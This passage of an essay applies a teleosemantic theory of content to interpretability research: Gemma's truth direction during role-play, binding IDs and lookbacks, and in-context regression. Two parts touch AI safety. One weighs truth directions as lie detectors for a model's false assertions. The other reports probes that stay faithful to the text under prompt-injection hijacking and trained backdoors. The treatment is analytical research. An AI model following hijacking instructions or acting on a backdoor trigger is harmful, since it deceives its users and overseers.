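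Lampinen and colleagues then varied the set-up to find out what caused the reversal. Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation, so replaying someone else's script was enough to cause it. A similar change occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. They also replayed a debate, scripted by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the answers about consciousness switched sides each time the speaker changed.

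Explicit fiction had much less effect. A request for a science-fiction story, followed by a story about a civilisation inside the sun, hardly moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma moved it somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. This reversed much of the shift, though the margin didn't become positive again. Model size also seemed to matter. A version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters showed the same reversals as the largest version, which has 27 billion, while a version with 4 billion changed little.

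### False about the world or true to the role?

After the chakra conversation, Gemma is in a state that marks a false claim as true. Whether this state is accurate depends on what training selected the mechanism that produces it to do, and there are at least three candidates for that function.

| The producer's function is to mark | Training must have favoured | Verdict on the state |
|---|---|---|
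| The answer that the text will give next | Predicting the next words, whatever they say | Correct, if the conversation goes on that way |
| What the current speaker holds to be true | Keeping track of what different speakers hold | Correct |
| What is true in the world | Accurate answers, even in conversations like this one | False |

On opposite day, the expected answer was the false one, but the direction still picked out the true one. This is only weak evidence against the first candidate, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the direction to behave that way on opposite day, and it may not do so elsewhere.

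The first two candidates can differ even when the real world isn't involved. Maren's orrery exists only in the prompt. Suppose the prompt adds that Joss, who lies about everything, tells a visitor the orrery is his. The text now links the orrery to Joss, but in the story it still belongs to Maren. A circuit that only copied earlier words might wrongly associate the orrery with Joss, but a mechanism whose function is to record owners in a story should not.

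The second candidate explains most of the results. On opposite day, a speaker says the opposite of what they think, but their views stay the same. In a debate, the speaker changes with every turn, and so do the views. Someone who writes a story about people inside the sun doesn't believe there are any. Someone who believes in chakras will usually still agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum, which would explain why results on the general questions hardly changed. On this reading, the mapping rule is constant and only the adaptor changes, from one speaker's views to another's, so we don't have to assume that a conversation changes the rule for some topics but not others. Pre-training could easily have produced such a mechanism, because its texts include many people who are mistaken or arguing, and their views are a good guide to what they write next.

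The third candidate is right only if, at some point in training, tracking the world helped the model even during role-play. Post-training might have rewarded this if the judges marked the model down for getting carried away in long conversations. The state would then be an ordinary mistake, in which a mechanism works as usual on bad input. Whether this happened is a fact about how Google trained Gemma, which nobody can learn from the activations.

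The second and third candidates might both be partly right. One mechanism could have the function of recording what the current speaker holds to be true, while post-training gave other mechanisms the function of keeping the model in the role of a truthful speaker. In the chakra conversation, the record would then be correct, and the failure would be in whatever let the model leave that role. This reading seems the most plausible, though the experiments weren't designed to test it.

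All these verdicts assume that something in the model uses the state. Lampinen and colleagues measured the state after the model had read the answer, so they couldn't check whether it affects which answer the model gives. In their intervention, they shifted activations along a different direction, which they fitted just before the answer. In an empty context, this shift made Gemma more inclined to say "yes". After the chakra conversation it made Gemma more inclined to say "no", but the effect didn't reverse after the consciousness conversation. A constant mapping rule doesn't predict the reversal. If the two directions turn out to be closely connected, that would be a real problem for the idea that only the adaptor changes.

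### Reading the state as a belief

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that Gemma was playing a role, rather than that it came to believe in chakras. Their best evidence is the debate, where Gemma's internal state changed sides with each change of speaker, which beliefs don't normally do. If the state records what the current speaker believes, it resembles an actor's knowledge of a character's beliefs, which the actor needn't share.

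Gemma's partial recovery after the correction doesn't show that it still believed the truth during the role-play. It could still access some of the relevant information, but this may only have been in the weights. To show that Gemma had a belief of its own during the role-play, someone would have to find a state that stayed the same when the role changed and still influenced what the model did. Lampinen and colleagues didn't find one, and there may be none.

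This matters for people who want to use such directions as lie detectors, stopping a conversation whenever a model asserts something that its own state marks as false. Such a detector would have missed the false claims in the chakra conversation on any of the three readings, but the remedy depends on which reading is right. If the state's function is to track the world, it is malfunctioning or has had bad input, and better training might make it reliable again. If its function is to track the speaker's views, it is already working properly, and making it more accurate would only give a better record of the role's views.

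## Binding names to properties in a prompt

The experiments on Gemma found a direction that may record a speaker's views, but they didn't show which later parts of the model use it. Researchers know much more about how models use a simpler record, of which name goes with which property. Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." and is then asked where Bob lives. To answer, it must have recorded which person goes with which city, because the same four names could come from a text in which Bob lives in Paris. Keeping track of these pairings is known as the binding problem. The pairing may never have occurred before this prompt, so the record must be in the activations, as with Maren and her orrery.

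### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve the problem with tags, which they call binding IDs. A tag works like a cloakroom number. The attendant puts the same number on a coat and on its owner's ticket, and it doesn't matter which number it is. In the model, a tag is a vector added to whatever else the state contains:

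state at "Bob" = n(Bob) + t₂

state at "Rome" = c(Rome) + u₂

Here n(Bob) and c(Rome) depend only on the words, while t₂ and u₂ are the tags of the second pair. These two tags are different vectors, and they "match" only in the sense that the model pairs them. Alice and Paris have their own matching tags, t₁ and u₁. To find Bob's city, the model selects the city whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with prompts about people who live in the capitals of various countries. They couldn't measure a tag by itself, so they estimated the difference t₂ − t₁ by subtracting the state at the first name from the state at the second and averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference at "Alice" and subtracting it at "Bob" swaps the names' tags without changing the words.

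Without any swap, the model gave the right answer at least 99% of the time, after a correction for its tendency to favour cities that come later in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the names' tags or only the cities' tags, accuracy fell to 0–3%, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. When they swapped both, each name's tag again matched that of its own city, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made no difference.

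Swapping the tags also affected reasoning that went beyond looking up a city. In one task, the question added facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour one of the people likes. LLaMA-65b got 73% to 79% right. Swapping one set of tags reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both restored it almost completely.

Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and the swaps worked more reliably in larger models. In at least one task, however, a smaller model used no tag. When it had to link the letters of a multiple-choice question to the answers they stood for, it stored each letter directly with its answer.

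### Looking back

Later work explains how the match takes place. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied prompts about boxes and their contents. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, credit them with the discovery that models mark the order in which things appear. Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Applied to Alice and Bob, their account runs as follows:

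1. The model marks "Bob" as the second name and "Rome" as the second city.
2. It copies Bob's mark to the state at "Rome", where the copy serves as an address. When the question mentions Bob, another copy of the mark goes to the final position, where it serves as a pointer.
3. Attention at the final position matches the pointer to the address and fetches the mark of the city stored there, "second city".
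4. That mark serves as a new pointer, and a second lookup fetches "Rome" itself.

An induction circuit copies information about "Maren" only to the next word. Here the model copies the same mark to both the record and the later question so that it can match them.

The best evidence for the two separate lookups comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the final position from one story into another. With Alice and Bob, this would mean copying that state from "Bob lives in Oslo. Alice lives in Lima." into the original prompt, with the same question about Bob both times. If the state already contained the answer, the model should output "Oslo". If it only contained a pointer to the first city, the model should output "Paris", which is wrong for both prompts. In the stories about drinks, states from layers 34 to 52 acted as pointers, and states from after layer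 56 contained the answer.

Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training would produce such a mechanism. When a model reads "Rome", it has no information about which question will follow, so it helps to store the city with an address that would work for any later question. This is the pre-cached part of the training signal that Rofin and colleagues measured in Othello models.

### Longer lists

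Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) went beyond the easy case of two pairs in *Mixing Mechanisms*, testing nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on much longer lists. They found that position in the list was only one of three things the models used. If the question is where Bob lives, a model can look for the second pair, for the pair that contains "Bob", or for "Rome" itself, using a pointer fetched in an earlier step. The last method matters most for questions like "Who lives in Rome?". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "Bob" can't contain anything about the city that comes after it, and a search for a name stored with "Rome" would fail.

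To separate the three, they built pairs of prompts such that copying the final state from one to the other would give a different answer for each method. In lists of 20 groups, place alone settled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. They summarised this in a formula for the score of the i-th group:

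score(i) = w_P × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L × [i = i_L] + w_R × [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on the place i_P that the first method picks out, and its width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the group is the one its method picks out, and 0 otherwise. For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from place alone scored 0.44, which is worse than assuming that every group is equally likely (0.50).

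With about 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, information about place almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and the search by name also became weaker. The signal for place, like a bee's dance, is accurate only to within an area. That is enough for two cities but not sufficient on its own for 20.

Models can also fail when they must link one word to two people. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes prompts such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" has to be linked to both Alice's action and Bob's. Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, failed at this, and open models performed near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, but the experiments don't show how.

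### How a network learns to bind

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) give the best record of how a network acquires a binding mechanism during training. They trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs made of lines like "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". At the end of each program, the network had to give the value of one variable. Tracing that value could take up to four steps, and the programs also contained irrelevant lines.

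The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then accuracy jumped to 56% because the network began to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains of assignments tend to start early in the program. In the last phase it learned to follow the chain, and accuracy rose above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues then found separate parts of the activations for variable names and for their values. Replacing either part with its counterpart from another program had the predicted effect 87% of the time for names and 92% for values.

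Following the chain lowered the loss where guessing from the first line had failed, which is the kind of history that Millikan's theory requires. But when the answer was on the first line, the trained network still often took it directly from there, and used the general mechanism only where that guess would have been wrong. Two routes can therefore put the same 8 into the final state. The first persisted because answers are often on the first line, and the second because it traced the variable's value, so on Millikan's account their products have different functions even when they are the same number in the same place. Likewise, a model that outputs "Alice lives in Paris" may have used her tag, or it may have picked the first city in the text.

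What a network learns also depends on the variety of its training text. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They measured how often swapping a tag made the network give the other person's attribute. This happened 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words and nearly always with every larger vocabulary. It also happened nearly always in a simple network without attention, so transformers aren't the only networks that can acquire this function.

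A companion task shows why correct answers aren't enough to establish the function. The network received a pattern such as "cat dog dog" and had to continue another sequence with the same pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two possible patterns, it reached 95% accuracy on new examples, but the equivalent swap worked only 5% of the time. Like the adding machine with a stored table, it gave the right outputs without the general mechanism. Much longer training produced that mechanism.

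Li and Webb's results also bear on the range of admissible adaptors. In one version of the binding task, each word appeared in training only as a person or only as an attribute, and the test reversed these roles. The tag swap then worked only 44% of the time. A network trained on text in which "Paris" is always a city might thus have trouble with a woman named Paris who lives in Florence.

Both studies used small networks trained on a single kind of task, so we can only infer LLaMA's history. The inference seems reasonable, because ordinary text constantly introduces people and then refers back to facts about them. A model could not predict such text well by memorising every combination of a person and a city.

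### What carries the content?

The six entries of the schema can now be filled in for Bob.

| Entry | Bob and Rome |
|---|---|
| Producer | The components that put tags on names and cities |
| Required relation | A person and a city have partner tags if the text places that person in that city |
| Adaptor | Bob's living in Rome, as given in the text |
| Range of admissible adaptors | New pairings of people and cities, as long as the model can tell their tags apart |
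| Consumer | The attention heads that match tags and fetch the city |
| Further effect | "Rome" becomes more probable when someone asks where Bob lives |

The producer is the least certain entry. Feng and Steinhardt studied what the tags do once they exist but left open how the model makes them. Prakash and colleagues found the marks on the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 and on the drinks in layers 33 to 38, but these ranges don't identify which parts of the model write them.

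It is also unclear which item has the content. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. Such a direction can stand for the same thing in every prompt, whereas the tag attached to Bob in this text may be attached to Joss in the next.

Prakash and colleagues' results fit the view that the tag has a constant meaning, namely "second", since their marks follow the order in which things appear. However, when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags of both the names and the cities, so that the "first" tags were on Bob and Rome, the model still answered correctly. They also altered the model's position signals so that it processed the two names as if they had changed places, and this made almost no difference. For questions about where someone lives, the tags only have to match. If another part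 of the model uses the same tags to answer questions about order, the tags may also represent order for that consumer.

The next candidate is the tagged pair, Bob together with Rome. The pair can be true or false, which a tag alone can't be if its only function is to match. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences estimated from prompts about favourite foods. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors. This suggests that the model uses the same tags for many relations. The match by itself seems to mean something like "these belong together" rather than "lives in", so other information must supply the relation. If the prompt also includes Bob's birthplace, Oslo, the model needs more than matching tags to tell which city he lives in.

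The pair also depends on the rest of the arrangement. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one pair's tags close to the other's, accuracy fell to about 50%, because the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. A shift in one pair's tags causes this confusion only if another pair has similar tags. So one might assign the content to the whole arrangement, as a single record that Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, though the arrangement may not exist in any one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that, for prompts about seven boxes with changing contents, probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's state at the final word. A failed probe is weak evidence, but the result fits Prakash and colleagues' picture, in which the model leaves each record where it is and fetches only what a question needs.

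The pair seems the best choice because it is the smallest item that can be wrong about where Bob lives, and because the consumer looks up one pair at a time. The other tags help determine which city Bob's tag picks out. Kingsbury's belief about play-dough similarly had its own content but got that content from its place in a larger system.

What the pair represents also depends on which consumer uses it. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and found that the state at the end of each description contained information about both that character's trait and the previous character's, in largely unrelated directions. In the present example, the state at the end of the second sentence might contain both Bob's city and Alice's. The model used the information about the previous character to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting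 traits. It did not use this information to answer direct questions, such as what the tall person's name is, although a probe could extract the answer from it. Any content that the information about the previous character has must therefore come from the consumers that do use it.

### Bob in Paris

Suppose the text still says that Bob lives in Rome, but the producer mistakenly gives "Bob" the tag t₁, which is paired with the tag on "Paris". When asked where Bob lives, the model answers "Paris".

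As an example of the lookup, suppose the tags, once the model has prepared them for comparison, are (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second. Let a city's score be four times the dot product of its tag with Bob's, and let attention be proportional to the exponential of the score. If Bob has the right tag, Rome scores 4 and Paris 0, so Rome gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 98%, of the attention. If he has the wrong tag, Paris gets about 98%. The consumer still does what it did when it succeeded, so the error is in the record.

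Several steps lead from this to the claim that the record is false:

1. Training kept the producer because matching tags helped the model to predict text, and they helped when the people and cities that matched also belonged together in the text.
2. The adaptor is Bob's living in Rome, so the producer's adapted function was to give Bob and Rome partner tags.
3. The record inherits the rest of the producer's task, which is to get the consumer to fetch the city where the text places Bob.
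4. By the rule that explains past successes, a match between Bob and Paris corresponds to Bob's living in Paris.
5. The text places him in Rome, so the record misrepresents his city.

The inherited function explains why the answer is a failure, and the rule explains which false thing the record represents. As with the mistaken dance, the content depends on the item's shape. This also avoids the disjunction problem, in which the match would mean "lives in Paris or, on occasion, in Rome" and so be true. Wrong matches during training raised the loss by making the right word less probable, so they don't help to explain why the mechanism is there and don't belong in the rule.

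The verdict is less clear when the tag is only partly wrong. If Bob's tag is (0.6, 0.4), Paris scores 2.4 and Rome 1.6, and Paris gets about 69% of the attention. The record is then closer to false than to true, but not clearly false. It would be arbitrary to say that the content changes from "Rome" to "Paris" at exactly 50%. It may be better to call the record a poor one that becomes more clearly false as the tag moves towards (1, 0).

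An experimenter can also produce the answer "Paris" by swapping the tags. As with the altered mark in the induction circuit, the record is then false by the same rule, but it is doubtful whether the record inherits a function.

### What a sceptic could say

A sceptic can accept that the vectors exist but deny that they have content. On this view, the match between two tags explains why the model said "Paris", and adding that the record is *about* Bob's city doesn't improve the prediction. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text, but they add in a footnote that this is shorthand and that they don't assume models have beliefs like ours. For the sceptic, when the model makes a mistake, only its answer is wrong, and it is wrong because a person who has read the text can compare the answer with it.

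The point about prediction holds equally for bees. Someone who knew enough about their nerves could predict every flight without mentioning nectar. Content is worth mentioning only to explain why a mechanism that matches tags exists at all, or to distinguish a bad record from a bad use of a good one.

A more specific objection is that the record concerns words and not people. The evidence is against the simple version of this objection, in which a match only means that "Rome" came soon after "Bob", like the mark that an induction circuit uses. Tags estimated from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in Paris and Rome respectively" worked almost as well as the task's own tags, with 87% accuracy, although the words there come in a different order. Prakash and colleagues' stories provide stronger evidence, because the model's answers about a character's beliefs depend on whether that character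 could see what the other one did. A record of neighbouring words wouldn't explain why adding a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla changes the answer to a question about Bob, even though the sentence about Carla's drink stays the same.

If training only rewarded prediction, the record is probably about what the text states, not where anyone lives, for the same reason as with the novel in which London has no river. The misrepresentation in the worked example is therefore an error about which city Bob lives in according to the text, and the example needs only an error of that kind.

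The sceptic may also doubt that the tag caused the answer. The model might have tagged Bob correctly, so that the record is true, but said "Paris" for another reason, such as a habit of giving the first city. Settling this requires looking at the record as well as the answer.

### A true record and a false answer

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces probes that read such records as simple statements. From a text about a nurse called Greg and a physicist called Laura, the probes aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). For Bob, the output would be something like LivesIn(Bob, Rome). The probes can find only properties and relations from a fixed list. Feng and colleagues trained them on simple template sentences, but they still worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated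 into Spanish.

They then looked at three situations in which models give answers that don't fit the text. In one, the prompt contained an instruction meant to hijack the model. In another, the model had a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. In the third, the model's answers followed gender stereotypes. In all three, the probes still recovered statements that were faithful to the text. If the same held for Bob, the probe would give LivesIn(Bob, Rome) while the model output "Paris", and the record would not be a misrepresentation.

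But we should judge the rest of the model differently in each of the three situations. If the model ignores a correct record of Greg's job because most nurses in its training text were women, the fault lies between the record and the answer, where a general expectation has overridden a fact stated in the text. With a hijacking instruction, the model may be following instructions, as post-training favoured, but following the wrong person's. With a backdoor, training selected some part of the model for giving a false answer after the trigger, so that part performs its function when the model says "Paris". The same model can thus contain a record whose function is to guide it to the right city and another mechanism whose function is to prevent that.

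Even if a record has no effect on one answer, its meaning need not come from the probe. The usual producer made the record, and if the usual consumers rely on such records in ordinary prompts, it has the same function here as it does there. A probe alone can't show that the consumers rely on them. The tag swaps show that models use records of this kind, but a full case would need both methods on the same model and the same prompts.

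## In-context regression: how wide the trained function is, and whether learning in context adds its own

To find Bob's city, a model only has to pick out a word in the text. Other prompts require it to estimate something that isn't in the text. For example, a prompt might list pairs of numbers that all follow one hidden rule, then give the first number of a new pair and leave the model to estimate the second. Researchers can control exactly which rules a model is trained on, so this task is a good test of how far a trained function extends beyond its training cases.

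### One prompt, three estimates

The usual set-up goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Researchers train a small transformer from scratch on many sequences of number pairs. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own slope w, and every pair follows y = wx plus random noise. The model learns to predict each y from the pairs before it.

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2.1) and (2, 3.9), followed by x = 3. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors:

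w = Σxy / Σx² = (2.1 + 7.8) / (1 + 4) = 1.98

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero. With a penalty of 1:

w = 9.9 / (5 + 1) = 1.65

This is the better method if steep slopes are rare. (A penalty of 1 is ideal if the slopes follow a bell curve around zero with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1.)

Suppose instead that the model was trained only on slopes 1 and 4, equally often. The best strategy in training was then to work out which of the two had produced the examples. Slope 1 misses the examples by 1.1 and 1.9, and slope 4 misses them by 1.9 and 4.1, so their squared errors sum to 4.82 and 20.42. With noise of variance 1, each slope gets a weight proportional to exp(−sum/2). Slope 1 is therefore about 2,400 times as likely as slope 4, and the weighted average slope is 1.001. For x = 3, the three methods predict 5.94, 4.95 and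 3.00.

Least squares would also have done fairly well on training prompts whose slopes were all 1 or 4. Good performance in training is therefore compatible with two different relational functions. The mechanism might have the function of matching whatever slope the prompt has, or only of picking the best fit among the slopes used in training. The adaptor is the prompt's slope in both cases, but the first function allows any slope as an adaptor, while the second allows only 1 and 4.

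The noise also helps show what the estimate is about. In the random Othello games, the list of moves and the board always agreed. Here, a slope of exactly 2 could have produced examples that a slope of 1.98 fits best. The next y depends on the slope that produced the sequence, so training favours estimates of that slope over mere summaries of the examples. The estimate therefore seems to be about the process behind the text, though, like the bee's dance, it is best read as approximate.

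### How many slopes it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of slopes used in training. Each x was a list of eight numbers, so each slope was too, and a prompt contained up to 16 examples. They drew a fixed set of slopes at random, trained a transformer on about 128 million sequences that used only those slopes, and tested it on new slopes.

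With up to 64 slopes, the model behaved like the two-slope model above, doing about as well as possible on the trained slopes and badly on new ones. As the number of slopes grew, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 slopes. Just below it, further training on the same slopes made the model rely more on its list of trained slopes, while above it, further training moved its answers closer to those of ridge regression, even for slopes not in its training set.

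Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model could get this result by blurring its list, so that each stored slope also covers its neighbours. Their model did better on new slopes than the best possible blurred list. On slopes halfway between pairs of trained ones, a model trained on 32 slopes did no better than a method that uses the list, while a model trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

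Above the turning point, the model moved away from relying on the list, even though relying on it would have lowered the training loss further. This is a problem for the view that training gives a mechanism whichever function would lower the loss most. A historical function, however, requires only that an effect helped to explain why the mechanism is there, so hearts have the function of pumping blood even if a better pump is possible. Ridge regression meets this requirement because it greatly improved on what the model did at the start of training.

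Why the function should cover *any* slope is less obvious, since every past success in both models involved a slope on the list. Under Millikan's generality requirement, the answer depends on how each mechanism works. We have to refer to the listed slopes to explain the past successes of the model trained on 32 slopes, as with the adding machine that uses a stored table. For the model trained on 32,768 slopes, we seem to need only the examples and how the model combines them. A function can therefore cover unlisted slopes even if none appeared in the model's history.

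*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the transition doesn't depend on which slopes the experimenter tests. This fits a historical theory well, because a mechanism's function shouldn't change with how someone later tests it.

Raventós and colleagues found that the turning point roughly doubled when the slopes had twice as many components, and that it was lower for a smaller model. They also point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so the figure of 32,768 can't be used as a threshold for a language model.

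### A function that narrows with training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked at how the balance between the two strategies changes over time. They used three tasks: regression, labelling items, and predicting the type of the next ball drawn from an urn. In each, they compared a transformer with a memorising predictor, which considers only the trained cases, and a generalising predictor, which considers every case that could have occurred. They found that the transformer's outputs were close to a weighted average of the two, with weights given by:

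share of the memorising predictor = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks, and C measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Early in training, C outweighs the first term, which favours the simpler generalising predictor. As N grows, the first term grows to match C. They fitted only three constants, α, γ and one inside C, across 11 training runs. In regression, the formula then predicted the models' outputs with a mean R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

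When η is 0, the two predictors count equally. In the worked example, the model would then estimate a slope of about 1.33, halfway between 1.001 and 1.65. The function of the mechanism behind such an answer is unclear, because we can't tell from a formula fitted to outputs whether there are two mechanisms with different functions or a single one that does something in between.

The formula also implies that further training can narrow a mechanism's function. With a moderate number of trained cases, a model first generalises and later memorises. As it memorises, its performance on trained slopes improves, but the range of slopes it can match shrinks. If recent selection determines function, as it may for a penguin's wing, the range of admissible adaptors shrinks too. An earlier checkpoint could then contain a mechanism for matching any slope, and a later checkpoint of the same model could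 contain one for choosing from a list of trained slopes.

Researchers disagree about whether enough variety prevents memorising. Raventós and colleagues found that above the turning point their models kept getting closer to ridge regression, even with two million training steps. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, though their formula allows the time this takes to grow without limit. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) predicts a general phase that lasts longer with more variety but eventually ends. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical diversity above which the model never memorises. The function of an actual model depends only on what it was doing when its developers stopped training it.

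### Slopes outside the trained region

Randomly chosen training slopes are scattered everywhere, so a new slope never falls in a region that training missed entirely. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left whole regions out of training. All their slopes had length 1, so we can picture them as points on a globe. They trained on a cap of slopes within some angle of the north pole and tested on slopes from the entire globe.

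When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, models did well inside it and worse outside. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere, even near the south pole. On an ordinary globe, a 120° cap covers three-quarters of the surface, so the models extended their ability to the remaining quarter. The threshold stayed near 120° for slopes with more components and for networks of different depths, but noise in the examples raised it to about 135°.

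A perfect statistician who believed that only the trained slopes were possible could not have done this, because every estimate would have stayed inside the cap. Goddard and colleagues note that the models generalised because they failed to fit their training distribution perfectly. With few examples in the prompt, though, the narrower models beat least squares on slopes inside their cap, just as a model trained only on slopes of 1 and 4 is right to answer 1 when those are the only possibilities.

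Larger slopes are harder for these models than slopes in a new direction. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened that range. The table below gives the errors for straight lines (y = a + bx). The last column divides each error by the average squared value of the correct answer.

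| Coefficients in the test | Mean squared error | Relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

The relative errors look more like a steep slope than the cliff Naim and colleagues describe, since the model is still roughly right at twice the trained range. But least squares stays exact throughout, because the examples contain no noise and fully determine the line.

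One cause is that transformers normally rescale the last internal vector to a standard size before reading the answer from it, which limits how large the answer can be. A model with this limit could estimate the slope correctly and still give the wrong answer. But the limit isn't the whole explanation, because when Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final rescaling, it did just as well inside the trained range and about as badly outside it. They also found that as the final x moved outside its trained range, attention in the first layer became concentrated on the equivalent of about 1.8 positions, so most of the examples hardly counted.

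These results are compatible with those of Goddard and colleagues, who varied the direction of the slope and kept its length fixed. Their models also worked on slopes shorter than any in training. But Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on slopes at right angles to all the trained ones, so models don't always generalize to new directions either. The range of admissible adaptors extends only as far as the explanation of past successes does, not to every slope, and experiments have to determine how far that is.

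### What an estimate means when the slope is out of range

Suppose training only included slopes up to 1 and a prompt has a slope of 5. The model forms a state that leads it to answer as if the slope were 2. If 5 is outside the range, the mechanism never had the adapted function of matching a slope of 5, so the state doesn't inherit that function.

The state can still have content. Estimates as a kind have their own history, as waggle dances do. Later parts of the model used estimates to predict y, and this worked when the actual slope was the one that corresponded to the state. By that rule, the state falsely represents the slope as 2. Similarly, if a bee finds flowers farther away than any dance can indicate, she might dance the longest run she can and send recruits to an empty field. Her dance would be false even though she couldn't have danced correctly.

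We can treat the two-slope model's answer of 1 in the same way. The model did what its training favoured, so nothing malfunctioned, but its estimate is wrong about this prompt. We could instead say that the mechanism has the function of matching any slope, and that steep slopes violate the Normal conditions for performing it. That would change our description of the producer, but the estimate would still be false.

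If the ceiling on answers makes the model give the same answer for slopes of 5, 7 and 10, we should keep the rule that explains its past successes and accept that it is wrong about all three. Its state would be true if it meant "at least this steep", but no past success supports that reading, because training contained no steeper slopes.

### Learning without changing the weights

Every function discussed so far has come from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that a prompt with worked examples can also create functions. Their example was Patel and Pavlick's colour task, where success depends on the colours and not just on the text. They regarded in-context learning as genuine learning because other researchers had shown it to be equivalent to a kind of gradient descent. In a later version of the paper, they describe an inner optimisation process that selects activation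 patterns while the model runs. If they are right, a new state may not need to inherit a function, because it has its own very short history of selection.

The claim about gradient descent comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their argument is easy to follow with a single slope. Suppose we start from w = 0 and want to reduce the average of half the squared errors on N examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives:

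w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then (η/N) Σ (x·xᵢ) yᵢ. In an attention head without the exponential, each coefficient is just the dot product of query and key. If the query is x, the keys are xᵢ and the values are yᵢ, the head outputs Σ (x·xᵢ) yᵢ, which is the same sum apart from a constant factor that the model's weights can supply. A single attention head can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights.

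With the two examples above and η = 0.2, the first step gives a slope of 0.99 and a prediction of 2.97 for x = 3. Further layers can carry out further steps, which give slopes of 1.485, 1.73 and so on, approaching 1.98. The construction adjusts the y values directly without storing the slope explicitly, so anyone looking for the state that represents the slope may find only one that is spread over several positions.

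Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a one-layer model of this kind on regression tasks, and the weights it learned matched their construction. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained models to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems. Early layers joined each item to the one before it, much as previous-token heads do. Later layers fitted a rule to the joined items, and that rule exists only in the activations.

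There are several reasons not to extend this to language models without more evidence:

- Other methods give similar answers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) proposes a faster method that also uses the curvature of the loss. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly from a formula, with no gradual improvement at all.
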